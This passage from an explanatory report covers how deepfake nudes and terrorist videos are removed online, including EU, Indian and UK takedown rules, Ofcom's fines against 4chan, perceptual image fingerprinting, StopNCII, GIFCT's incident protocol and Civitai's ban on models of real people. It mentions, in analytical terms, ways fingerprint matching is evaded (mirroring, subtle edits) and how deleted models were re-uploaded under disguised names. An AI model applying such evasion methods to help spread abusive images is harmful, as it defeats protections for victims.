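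Those apps will also be harder to police than X. On December 3, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge the ban, but a site with no European office or staff has little reason to obey it. Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta, which it can reach more easily, how they prevent such apps from spreading on their platforms.

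## Removal rules in the EU, the UK and India, and sites beyond their reach

A ban on nudification tools does not remove pictures that are already online. People outside the United States can use their own countries' laws to get them taken down, though many of the hosts are American. The EU, the UK and India set very different deadlines, and their rules vary on who can trigger them.

### The European procedure

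Suppose Ruth lives in Dublin. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires every host that serves people in the EU, however small, to give her an electronic way to report illegal material. Under Article 16, the form should ask her to explain why the picture is illegal, give its exact URL and her name and email address, and confirm that she believes in good faith that the notice is accurate. She doesn't need to own a copyright, because the same form has to work for anything that breaks EU or national law, including threats and counterfeit shoes.

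Article 16 requires the host to decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", but sets no deadline in hours. The host must then tell Ruth the result and how she can challenge it. If a careful host could tell from her notice, without a detailed legal examination, that the picture is illegal, the host counts as knowing about it and can lose its safe harbour if it does nothing. Hosts therefore have more reason to act in a clear case, such as a fake nude of a teacher, than in a dispute about whether a restaurant review is defamatory.

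Article 17 protects the uploader by requiring the host to explain what it removed or restricted, which law or which of its own rules it relied on, whether a notice prompted the decision and whether software played a part. The host may reveal who complained only where strictly necessary. In the 2024 audit, by contrast, X emailed the full copyright notices to the uploaders.

Either side can then complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months, under Article 20. The platform can't use software alone to decide these complaints. If it stands by its decision, Article 21 lets the losing side go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The body should normally decide within 90 days, and it charges users little or nothing. If the platform loses, it pays, but it doesn't have to follow the ruling.

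This is close to what the Take It Down Act lacks. An uploader can object, but the picture stays down in the meantime and Ruth doesn't have to sue anybody. The weakness is that ninety days is far too long for a news outlet that has had a story removed during an election campaign.

Under Article 22, a national regulator can name an organisation with a record of accurate reporting as a trusted flagger, and platforms must then handle its notices first. The regulator can withdraw the status if the notices are poor. Under Article 23, a platform must, after a warning, temporarily stop processing notices from anybody who frequently sends plainly unfounded ones. This should help against a firm that sends hundreds of useless reports under its own name, but it would do little against the man who sold the Monitori takedown, because he could use a new name for each job.

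Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover are exempt from Articles 20 to 23. Many of the sites in victims' complaints are probably small enough to qualify, so Ruth could report her picture to them but would have no right to appeal their decision.

### What the appeals and the database reveal

According to the European Commission, outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, and a platform can lose by failing to answer, so 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often platforms are wrong. The number of disputes is also very small for three services with hundreds of millions of European users, so most mistakes probably never reach a dispute body.

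Platforms must also send their explanations to a public database, which Truong and colleagues used to calculate removal delays. *The Digital Services Act's Transparency Database*, by Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci, examines the database's first 100 days, when eight large social networks submitted 353 million records. The paper found that many entries were inconsistent and that X's were the worst.

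Even perfect entries wouldn't show whether a removal was justified, which matters most, because the records contain no personal data and no copy of the post. A researcher can see that a platform removed a video as hate speech but can't watch the video to check. The database is useful for measuring how fast platforms say they act, but not how often they remove lawful material.

### India's three hours

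India requires much faster removal. On February 10, 2026, its government amended the rules for online services, effective ten days later. Services now have three hours to remove unlawful material, down from 36. The deadline covers unlawful material in general as well as AI fakes, according to Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026).

India's three-hour deadline runs from a court or government order, not from an ordinary complaint (ThePrint, *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs*, 2026). Under an amendment from late 2025, a government order generally has to come from an official of at least joint secretary rank or from a senior police officer. A host that misses the deadline risks losing its safe harbour.

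Somebody like Ruth would use a different rule. The limit for sexual images and impersonation is two hours from a complaint by the person depicted or a representative, according to Outlook India's *AI, Anonymity and Accountability*. It used to be 24 hours. On paper, this is the fastest remedy for a fake nude in any of the countries discussed here, and a victim can use it without first convincing an official.

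The amendments also define synthetic material for the first time. Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* describes it as audio or visual material that someone has created or altered by computer to appear "real, authentic or true" and that people could not tell apart from a real person or event. The definition excludes text and routine good-faith editing. Services must label synthetic material and embed information about its origin. Services also have wider duties to look for unlawful material themselves, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*.

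Critics object to the three-hour deadline and to officials' power to order removals. SabrangIndia's *Synthetic Content, Three-Hour Compliance and the Risk of Over-Removal* argues that the rules expand that power and raise questions about due process. Three hours leaves a host little time to consult a lawyer or hear from the person who posted the material. If an official orders the removal of a video that embarrasses a minister, the host can easily comply, while refusing would put its legal protection at risk over a stranger's post. Outlook India adds that services may have to disclose users' identities, which could endanger anonymous critics.

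The most relevant court ruling came in September 2025, before the new deadline, when the High Court of Karnataka rejected X's challenge to Sahyog, a government portal through which officials send removal orders. X had argued that the portal bypassed the safeguards in India's main blocking law, and it said it would appeal. The ruling makes it harder to argue that officials can't issue such orders at all, but it didn't decide whether three hours is a reasonable time to obey one.

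### Britain's 48 hours

The UK's new rule covers only intimate images shared without consent. The government announced it in February 2026, and it became law on April 29 as part of the Crime and Policing Act, which amends the Online Safety Act. Platforms must remove a reported image as soon as reasonably practicable and within 48 hours. Search engines must stop showing it in their results within the same time.

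A valid report has four parts, according to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026). The sender declares that the service contains an illegally shared intimate image, declares that they are the person shown or act for that person, gives enough information to find the image, and supplies contact details. Ministers can add requirements, such as evidence, if people abuse the system.

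The host can refuse to remove the picture if it considers that the picture doesn't meet the legal definition, or that the person who reported it is neither the subject nor her representative. *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a human-rights analysis by the UK's technology department (DSIT), presents this as a safeguard against malicious reports. The uploader can also use the complaints procedure that the Online Safety Act already requires. The performer in the earlier example, whose videos a stranger reported, would therefore have a formal way to object in Britain that she lacks in the United States.

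The British duty also covers more copies than the American one. It includes any that the host identifies as "substantially the same", so cropping Ruth's picture wouldn't get around it.

However, the duty concerns a platform's methods more than any one picture. The text ministers put to the House of Lords, in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), requires "proportionate systems and processes designed to take down" reported images. A platform that usually meets the deadline but misses it for Ruth might not have broken the law. Although that is little comfort to Ruth, it makes panicked deletion less likely, since one mistake won't necessarily bring a fine.

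Besides risking a fine, a company or person that ignores a formal Ofcom decision ordering them to deal with intimate images commits a crime, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026). The Act also lets ministers appoint trusted flaggers and set up a register of images that platforms would have to block.

The rule is not yet fully working, so there are no results to compare with the American ones. Ofcom (2026) promised in September to consult by the end of the year on the codes that tell companies how to comply. Ferguson (2026), a British broadband journalist and not the FTC chairman, reported in *Ofcom consults on forcing tech firms to remove non-consensual intimate images* that the consultation had begun by November 25.

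### Whether short deadlines cause over-removal

Germany provides the best test of a short deadline. Its NetzDG law gave large social networks 24 hours after a complaint to remove obviously unlawful posts, and usually seven days to remove other unlawful posts. Fines could reach €50 million. The law applied from January 2018 until the Digital Services Act largely replaced it in 2024. Critics predicted that the networks would delete whatever anyone reported.

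| Rule | Who starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| India, unlawful material | A court or senior official | 3 hours |
| India, sexual images and impersonation | The person depicted or a representative | 2 hours |
| Germany's NetzDG | Anyone who complained | 24 hours if obviously unlawful, otherwise usually 7 days |
| UK, intimate images | The person depicted or a representative | 48 hours |
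| EU, any illegal material | Anyone | No fixed limit |

The networks' own figures don't fit that prediction. Heidi Tworek and Paddy Leerssen collected them in *An Analysis of Germany's NetzDG Law* (2019). In the first half of 2018, Facebook removed 21% of the items people reported under the law, YouTube 27% and Twitter 11%. Google, by comparison, granted 97.5% of copyright requests.

A host can have a low removal rate and still remove posts wrongly. If people report a hundred lawful posts and the host deletes twenty, the rate is only 20%, but every deletion is wrong. The networks also checked posts against their own rules first, and deletions under those rules often didn't appear in the NetzDG figures. Facebook's total covered only 1,704 items, partly because its NetzDG form was hard to find. German authorities later fined the company €2 million for incomplete reporting.

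Platforms certainly made mistakes. In the law's first week, Twitter blocked the account of the satirical magazine *Titanic* after it parodied a far-right politician. For *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), the think tank The Future of Free Speech collected comments that had disappeared from popular Facebook pages and YouTube channels and had lawyers assess them. In the German samples, more than 98% were lawful.

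That figure is very weak evidence against NetzDG, because the researchers couldn't tell who had removed what. Platforms may delete lawful insults and spam under their own rules, page owners can delete comments they dislike, and people remove their own comments. The researchers also couldn't compare the figure with what it would have been in Germany without the law, and they would need that comparison to blame the deadline.

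Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz did have a comparison in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (2022), but they studied a different question. After the law took effect, tweets about refugees by followers of a far-right party became less hateful. Attacks on refugees also fell more in towns where more people had used far-right Facebook pages. This is evidence that the law had benefits, but it doesn't show how much lawful speech was lost.

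The German evidence counts against the prediction of mass deletion, but it can't rule out many smaller errors or settle the argument over India. NetzDG's 24-hour deadline applied only to obvious cases, and regulators could fine a network for systematic failures but not for an isolated wrong decision. In the removal model set out earlier, this makes *L*, the expected cost of leaving one unlawful post online, fairly small. Hosts have more reason to delete doubtful material under the American law, where they risk a penalty for each violation, and under the Indian rules, where they risk losing their safe harbour. The British rule is closer to the German one.

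### Ofcom and 4chan

All these rules depend on the host obeying them, or at least paying its fines. 4chan, an American message board, has refused to do either. On April 14, 2025 Ofcom asked the site for its assessment of the risks from illegal material, and after getting no answer it opened an investigation in June. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025), the regulator fined the site £20,000 in October for ignoring two requests for information, plus £100 a day. Ofcom later confirmed that the daily penalty had reached its maximum of £6,000.

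On March 19, 2026 it added £520,000. Of this, £450,000 was for failing to keep children away from pornography, £50,000 for not assessing risks and £20,000 for not explaining in its terms how it protects users. If 4chan continued to ignore the orders, it would owe a further £800 a day from April 3 to June 1, up to £48,000. All the penalties together could reach £594,000.

4chan sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington to stop the regulator from enforcing the British law in the United States, according to Hugo in *4chan Challenges Ofcom’s Jurisdiction under the UK’s Online Safety Act*. *US forum 4chan mocks UK watchdog as a giant hamster* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that 4chan responded to the March fine with a cartoon of a hamster. It had paid none of the earlier fines, according to City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’*. American courts don't generally collect other governments' penalties,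 so a company with no staff or money in Britain has little reason to pay them.

The American government has taken the companies' side more broadly. In August 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warned large technology companies that censoring Americans to comply with foreign laws, including British and European ones, could break American law. The recipients included Cloudflare and the domain registrar GoDaddy, which foreign regulators might ask for help against a site like 4chan.

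None of Ofcom's fines against 4chan was for leaving up a particular picture. The main fine came 11 months after the first request for information, while posts on 4chan disappear within days. If Ruth lived in Manchester and found her picture on 4chan, she might do better with a removal request under the US Take It Down Act. The Act doesn't limit requests to Americans, and 4chan explains how to send one. The British and American governments want much the same thing on intimate images, even if they disagree about each other's speech laws.

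### Going around the host

When a host won't cooperate, a regulator or victim can turn to the companies the host depends on. Ofcom can ask a court to make payment and advertising companies withdraw their services from a site, or to make internet providers block it in the UK. Ofcom reserves these requests for the most serious cases, and its record of the 4chan case up to April 2026 lists no such order.

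Some sites respond to the threat of enforcement by blocking users in the country. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a law firm's running record of the Act, reports that Ofcom contacted 25 high-risk services about intimate images. Several began adopting shared image fingerprints, and several others blocked British users. In October, Ofcom opened its first two investigations under this programme, into an image host and a content-sharing service that it did not name.

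A site that blocks British users is harder for Ruth's pupils and neighbours to reach, which may be what matters most to her. But the picture stays online for everyone else, and a pupil can still open it with a VPN, which makes him appear to be in another country. The block may also make it harder for Ruth to check whether the picture has been removed.

Search engines are often a better target than the site. Google and Microsoft have staff and assets in Britain, so they can't ignore Ofcom. The new British duty requires them to act within 48 hours. In the Lumen study, Google took a median of more than 11 days.

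Registrars and network companies can act against a whole site. The seizure of CFake and the closure of MrDeepFakes show how effective this can be, until the users or files turn up elsewhere. Acting against a whole site also makes mistakes more serious. In 2025, Spanish internet providers blocked Cloudflare addresses under court orders against pirated football streams. Many unrelated websites that shared those addresses went offline during matches. A court that blocked an entire image host to remove one fake nude would similarly harm everyone else who stores pictures there.

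In an end-to-end encrypted group chat, the company can't read the messages, so it can act only if a member reports one. If Ruth's pupils pass the picture around in such a group, perhaps none of them will want to report it, and Ruth can't see it to report it herself. Telegram's ordinary group chats aren't encrypted this way, so the company can read them. In September 2024, amid a scandal over fake nudes in South Korea, it removed 25 videos at the Korean regulator's request and apologised. By then police had started looking into the company.

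Victims therefore have the least recourse when their pictures are in closed groups, or on sites with no assets in a country willing to act. A search engine may hide a site from most people who look up the victim's name, but unless the site's owner is arrested, as in the CFake case, nobody can make them delete the file.

### One country's order for the whole world

A court could avoid some of these gaps by ordering a large platform to remove a picture worldwide. But RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the British law protects people in the UK and doesn't oblige platforms to restrict what users elsewhere can see.

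Other courts have gone further. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order for Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. At Google's request, a federal court in California blocked the order in the United States, relying on Section 230. In 2019 the EU's highest court held that European law doesn't stop a national court from ordering Facebook to remove a post worldwide. The post in that case insulted an Austrian politician, and many countries would consider it lawful criticism.

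Australia's internet-safety regulator tried something similar in 2024, after a 16-year-old boy stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed church service. X hid videos of the attack from Australian users, but the regulator wanted them removed worldwide because Australians could still watch them through a VPN. The Federal Court refused to extend a temporary order. The judge reasoned that the order would let an Australian regulator decide what people in every other country could see, and that foreign courts would probably ignore it.

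A worldwide removal order for an image like Ruth's would rarely hurt anybody with a good reason to see it, and a growing number of countries forbid such images anyway. The danger is in applying such orders to political material. If a British court can order a fake nude removed in every country, an Indian official can ask for the same power over a video of a minister, and a platform with a large Indian business may find it cheaper to agree.

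In practice, complaints under American copyright law can already remove material worldwide without any order. The complaints against Monitori took down its YouTube channel in every country.

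## Shared image fingerprints and the terrorist-attack protocol

If companies share fingerprints of reported pictures, somebody like Ruth doesn't have to send a new notice for every copy. Each company that has the fingerprint can block her picture at upload, before anyone sees it. Tech companies use the same method after terrorist attacks, when people may post thousands of copies of a killer's own video.

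### How matching works

The simplest fingerprints are exact, meaning that changing one pixel of a picture produces a completely different code. Two files with the same code are therefore almost certainly identical. Exact fingerprints can find the "known identical copies" that the Take It Down Act requires platforms to look for, but they miss copies that someone has cropped or another site has compressed.

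A perceptual fingerprint changes only a little when the picture changes a little. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) gives a simplified example. A program turns the picture grey, shrinks it and divides it into squares, then labels each square 1 or 0 depending on whether it is brighter or darker than average. These labels form the fingerprint, and the distance between two fingerprints is the number of positions where they differ. The host sets a threshold and treats the pictures as a match if the distance doesn't exceed it.

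In this invented example, the program divides each picture into four rows of four squares.

| Picture | Fingerprint | Distance from Ruth's picture |
|---|---|---|
| The fake nude of Ruth | 0110 1001 1100 0011 | 0 |
| A slightly cropped copy | 0110 1101 1100 0010 | 2 |
| A copy with a large caption | 1110 1011 1000 1010 | 5 |
| A mirror-image copy | 0110 1001 0011 1100 | 8 |
| A stranger's holiday photograph | 0100 1011 0110 0011 | 4 |
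| A new fake of Ruth in another pose | 1010 0101 0110 1001 | 8 |

With a threshold of 2, the host catches the cropped copy but misses the captioned one. With a threshold of 5, it catches both but also blocks the stranger's holiday photograph.

False matches increase quickly as the threshold rises. If unrelated pictures had random codes, about 0.2% of them would be within 2 digits of Ruth's (137 of the 65,536 possible codes) and 10.5% would be within 5. A site with a million uploads a day would wrongly match about 2,100 pictures at the lower threshold and 105,000 at the higher one, from a single entry in its list.

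Real fingerprints are much longer, which makes accidental matches far rarer. PDQ, a function Meta has released for anyone to use, produces 256 digits, and a common setting accepts up to 31 differences. But real pictures aren't random, and unrelated ones can still match. Ofcom shows two undoctored photographs that look nothing alike but get the same code from an Apple function. Pictures with large plain backgrounds are especially prone to false matches.

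The right threshold depends on what the host does with a match. If a moderator reviews every match, a false one wastes a minute of staff time, so the host can use a loose threshold. A host that blocks matches automatically needs a stricter one.

Perceptual fingerprints work well after ordinary changes, such as a new file format or a small watermark, but less well against deliberate evasion. The mirror image in the table looks almost the same to a person, but its fingerprint is as far from the original's as the new fake's is. Hosts can check for mirrored copies, but Ofcom warns that editing software can alter a picture in ways that people barely notice but that prevent current fingerprinting functions from recognising it.

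The new fake is a more basic problem, because the fingerprint describes how light and dark are arranged in one picture and contains nothing about who Ruth is. In Ofcom's example, two very different pictures of the same hamburger should not match, while two similar pictures of different hamburgers may. If an app undresses the same school photograph twice and keeps the pose and background, the results might be close enough to match, but they won't be if it puts Ruth's face in a new scene. To catch every fake of Ruth, a host would have to run facial recognition on everybody's uploads, which many people would consider worse than the problem.

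### Fingerprints made on the victim's device

SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, runs StopNCII, which lets adults submit fingerprints of intimate pictures of themselves. SWGfL created it with Meta in 2021, according to the service's *Supporters* page. Ruth would save the fake on her phone and select it on the StopNCII website. Software on the phone computes the fingerprint and sends only that, not the picture. SWGfL shares the fingerprint with participating companies, which look for matches on their services and decide what to do under their own rules.

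Unlike an ordinary notice, StopNCII doesn't require Ruth to own the copyright, fill in a form for every site or send her name to the person who posted the picture. She can also act before anyone posts it, which no notice allows. If a former boyfriend threatens to publish a picture she sent him, she can submit her own copy, and a participating company could block the upload. But she needs a copy of the picture, so StopNCII can't help a woman whose partner filmed her and kept the only recording.

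The fingerprints protect privacy well but imperfectly. Ofcom cites experiments in which researchers reconstructed rough versions of the original pictures from their perceptual fingerprints. Someone who stole the list might therefore learn something about what the pictures show.

By late 2025, people were using the service to protect two million images, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*. The figure doesn't measure how many copies companies have blocked, so it doesn't show how much abuse the service has prevented. Facebook and Instagram took part from the start, and TikTok, Bumble and Reddit joined later. The centre's priorities for 2026 included persuading more platforms to join and automatically passing on fingerprints of pictures that companies have taken down. Automatic sharing would help victims who report a picture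 to one site and have never heard of StopNCII.

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child abuse material in the United States, runs a similar service for pictures of people under 18. This service also computes the fingerprint on the user's device. NCMEC named it Take It Down in 2023, two years before Congress passed the Take It Down Act. Facebook, Instagram, OnlyFans and Pornhub were among the first platforms to use the service.

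Companies can match each other's fingerprints only if they compute them with the same function. Google and Meta used different formats for NCMEC's separate database of known abuse videos. NCMEC and Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-safety software, recomputed the fingerprints of more than 220,000 videos in formats the two companies could use, according to the Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM*. The project has now processed more than 784,000 videos, including 435,000 in 2025.

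StopNCII could not do the same, because it has never had the pictures. If companies adopted a better function, everyone who had used the service would have to fingerprint their pictures again, and some will have deleted their copies.

### The Christchurch video

On March 15, 2019, a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast 17 minutes of the attack live on Facebook. According to figures Facebook released that week, the live broadcast had fewer than 200 views, and no one reported it while it was live. The first report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began, 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, by which time it had about 4,000 views.

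That is much faster than any of the legal deadlines for removing intimate images, but it was still too slow, because someone had already put a copy on a file-sharing site and posted the link on 8chan, an anonymous message board. In the next 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, more than 1.2 million of which it blocked at upload. Up to 300,000 therefore appeared on the site, at least briefly, and Facebook did not say how many people saw them.

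Many got through because people had filmed the video playing on a screen, cropped it or edited it, and the results were no longer close copies. Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct versions, some different enough from the original that it had to find and fingerprint them separately.

The same versions were spreading on YouTube, Twitter and elsewhere. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) two years earlier. It already had a shared database of fingerprints but no agreed procedure for an emergency. Its members created one in response to Christchurch, according to GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework*.

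### The Content Incident Protocol

GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* sets four conditions for using the procedure:

- a terrorist, violent extremist or mass-violence attack has taken place
- the attacker or an accomplice broadcast or recorded it
- the video shows murder or attempted murder
- the video is spreading on members' platforms, or so widely elsewhere that it seems bound to reach them

GIFCT's operating board, made up of tech companies, decides whether to activate the protocol. Staff then alert all members and the relevant governments, and members add fingerprints of the video and related material to the database so others can look for matches. The protocol ends when members confirm that the amount of material has noticeably fallen. GIFCT then holds a formal review of what went wrong.

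Officials and companies rehearsed the protocol at the headquarters of Europol, the EU's police agency, in September 2019. GIFCT first activated it a month later, after a shooting in Halle, Germany, and eight more times by May 2025. One activation followed the racist murder of ten people in Buffalo, New York, in 2022. Twitch stopped the gunman's livestream within two minutes, but copies kept appearing elsewhere (Kramer, 2022, *The terrorism database big platforms rely on*), so other companies still had to act.

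GIFCT retired the protocol in 2025 and replaced it with a very similar procedure, the Perpetrator Content Incident. The board still decides whether to activate it. Two other alerts cover attackers who left a significant online trail but no video of the attack, and situations in which nobody yet knows what has happened.

GIFCT activated the new procedure at 8:46 a.m. Eastern time on October 21, 2026, after an attack in Kuching, Malaysia. It alerted its members, the Malaysian government and its own advisory committee. By the time it closed the incident about 31 hours later, members had added about 826 visually distinct items to the database, according to GIFCT's *Perpetrator Content Incident Activated in Response to Violent Extremist Event in Kuching* (2026).

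The number of items members add varies widely. They added about 6,681 in a similar period after an attack near Moscow, according to GIFCT's *Perpetrator Content Incident Activated in Response to Violent Extremist Event* (2025). After an attack in Germany the following summer, they added four, according to GIFCT's *Perpetrator Content Incident Activated in Response to Violent Extremist Event in Schongau* (2026). A low number could mean that the video barely spread or that people shared it without editing it.

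These announcements don't include when the video first appeared or how many uploads the companies blocked, so outsiders can't calculate the time to takedown or a figure to compare with Facebook's 80% for Christchurch. GIFCT says its members usually start exchanging information before the formal activation, so waiting for the board's decision may cause little delay.

The companies use the system more than they did. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 28 activations of all types in 2026 up to November 10, compared with 14 in all of 2025. Ten of the 28 were Perpetrator Content Incidents, more than the old protocol ever had. Attacks may have become more common, but GIFCT also rewrote its criteria in September 2025, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

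GIFCT says one reason for the rewrite was widespread concern about AI-generated material after attacks. Fingerprints would be a weak defence against such material. After the Christchurch attack, people had to edit a single video by hand, and 800 versions were already hard to handle. With a video generator, they could invent new scenes of the same attack, none of which would match the fingerprints of the real footage. In addition, the emergency procedure is for material the attacker produced, so a fake made by someone else might not qualify.

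### Secret lists and missing platforms

GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) lists about 2.4 million fingerprints in its database at the end of 2025. Nobody outside the member companies can search the database, and outsiders could learn little from the codes even if they had access. Ofcom warns that it can be impossible to find out why somebody added an entry to such a database, or to confirm that it contains no mistakes.

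Some of the secrecy is justified, because a person who knows the function and the entries can test edited copies until one gets through. GIFCT does publish its rules for what may go in the database. Its *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) allows material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list, material from attacks that trigger the emergency procedure, and a few other categories such as attackers' manifestos. GIFCT has also had outside terrorism researchers recommend ways to make the database more transparent and accurate, and promised to adopt recommendations during 2025, according to its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*.

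The rules are public, but without a published audit, the public has to trust the companies that the entries follow them. Even if 99.9% of the entries were correct, about 2,400 would be wrong. An independent auditor could check a random sample of entries against the companies' original files, much as Urban and colleagues checked copyright notices.

A shared list can also spread one company's mistake to all the others. For example, if a moderator fingerprints a terrorist group's video, the same clip may match when a journalist uses it to report on the group's crimes. Somebody could also add entries dishonestly. Ofcom cites a BBC report that OnlyFans had been accused of conspiring to blacklist its rivals. OnlyFans said the claims had no merit.

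GIFCT replies that it only shares information. It doesn't tell members what to remove, and members can record that they disagree with a label or think an entry breaks the rules. GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* says that a match lets a company review the material under its own terms. This is a good answer for companies that review their matches, but it doesn't address companies that block them automatically. Companies have strong reason to do that during an emergency, when thousands of copies are arriving.

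People whose material is in the database can't appeal to GIFCT. GIFCT's *FAQs* tells them to take questions about specific content to the member companies, and every member must have a way for users to appeal. But the journalist might win an appeal on YouTube and then have the same clip removed from Facebook, without learning that both companies were using the same entry. A better rule would require a company that restores something after an appeal to flag the entry for the other members, which the feedback system already makes possible.

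Critics of such databases also worry that governments will use them to censor. GIFCT says that governments have no access to its database, though they do sit on its advisory committee. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, GIFCT's director, Naureen Chowdhury Fink, names the United States, Britain and the EU among those that have taken turns on the committee. Civil-society groups hold a majority on it, but it can only advise, and the companies on GIFCT's board make the decisions.

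The most obvious gap is the platforms that don't take part. GIFCT had 44 member companies in November 2026 (GIFCT, 2026), up from four at its founding. Anthropic and GitHub joined in 2025, which could matter if anyone tries to use the protocol as a template for AI incidents. But X, one of the four founders, left the same year, saying it wanted to concentrate on its own safety work. X can still block videos itself, but it no longer gets other companies' fingerprints through GIFCT or contributes its own.

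Members must also publish transparency reports, hear appeals and commit to respecting human rights. GIFCT now helps small companies meet these conditions, and in 2025 it helped three platforms produce their first transparency reports. A site like 4chan is unlikely to want that help, so anyone determined to watch footage of a massacre will probably find it. But shared fingerprints can still keep the footage away from the much larger number of people who would come across it by accident, including the victims' families.

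## Removing harmful models from Civitai and Hugging Face

Shared fingerprints help hosts find copies of a picture, but they don't stop anyone from making new pictures. So some removal efforts target the models that make them.

Suppose one of Ruth's pupils trains an adapter on 20 photographs of her and uploads it to a model library. Anyone who combines the adapter with a suitable image model can produce as many pictures of Ruth as they like. An ordinary notice deals with a picture that already exists, but removing the adapter early could prevent thousands of fakes.

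A moderator who opens the model file finds only numbers, not pictures of Ruth, and the model may never have produced a sexual picture of her. The moderator has to judge it by its name, its description and any sample pictures the pupil chose to show. The Take It Down Act's removal duty probably doesn't cover such files, so Ruth depends largely on the library's own rules.

### How many models depict real people

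Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, studied two large libraries: Civitai, which is popular for image generation, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models of every kind. They first collected every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity", a tag uploaders use for models of real people. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, and they had been downloaded 14.9 million times. Four in five were adapters. Not everyone depicted was famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

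The researchers generated no pictures with these models for ethical reasons, so they can't tell how often people used them for sexual fakes. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" but only 0.1% "nsfw". The uploaders had a reason to be discreet, since Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people.

The researchers then searched both libraries for models whose names mentioned Stable Diffusion or Flux, two families of image model that anyone can download. They left out rarely used models and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand, using their names and descriptions. Of these, 2,081 depicted real people, and 96% of those depicted women.

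| Library | Stable Diffusion models depicting real people | Flux models depicting real people |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | 799 of 7,119 (11%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |
| Hugging Face | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 186 of 1,286 (14%) |

Civitai's rules prohibited showing real people in "any mature or suggestive context". Hawkins and colleagues point out that this applied to what visitors could see on the site, not to what a model could produce once downloaded. An uploader could therefore offer a model trained on explicit pictures of a woman as long as the sample images showed her dressed. Hugging Face's rules, as the researchers quote them, prohibited publishing content without the consent of the people in it. None of the model descriptions they examined mentioned consent, but the models were still available.

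People could ask Civitai or Hugging Face to remove a model of them, if they knew it existed. Civitai also let users offer bounties, which are rewards for making something to order. According to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), some bounty pages that asked for a real person's likeness carried a notice telling that person how to get the request removed. But that person is unlikely to be checking a model library for such requests.

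Civitai was stricter about models of children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no photorealistic models of minors. A model library can evidently choose to enforce a rule without waiting for complaints.

### Pressure from payment companies

In April 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content and stopped people from making money from content that showed real people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai still lost its card processor the next month. It told users that from May 23 they could not buy memberships or the site's currency by card, 404 Media reported in *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

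On May 22 Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, famous or not, including those suitable for children. Its notice, *Policy Update* (2025), said this was required to continue talks with specialist payment companies and had to be finished that week. Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act three days earlier, but platforms had a year to prepare for its removal duty, so the one-week deadline suggests that the payment companies mattered more than the laws.

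In July a second model-sharing site restricted pornographic and celebrity models, also under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

A payment company can act this quickly because it can refuse to do business with a site until a whole category of material is gone, without examining individual files. It also has little reason to care about mistakes, because *C*, the cost of removing something lawful in the removal model set out earlier, is close to zero for it. Civitai's ban therefore covered a harmless model of a politician as well as a model made for fake nudes, and an uploader with a good argument had no obvious way to appeal to the companies behind the ban.

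### Where the deleted models went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. It had left the files available to their uploaders for a short time, and volunteers on the chat service Discord organised to save them. Some shared software that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. By July 2025, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, under names such as "Test model".

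That is about a tenth of the models Civitai deleted. The true share could be higher, because the reporter could find only copies that the volunteers had listed. The volunteers had built a separate search site where people could enter a model's old name, old address or exact fingerprint and get a link to the renamed copy.

Hugging Face could use the same fingerprints to block the files. Changing a single number in a model would defeat an exact match, but someone would have to alter each file, upload it again and correct the list. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) recommends that model libraries share fingerprints of the models they ban.

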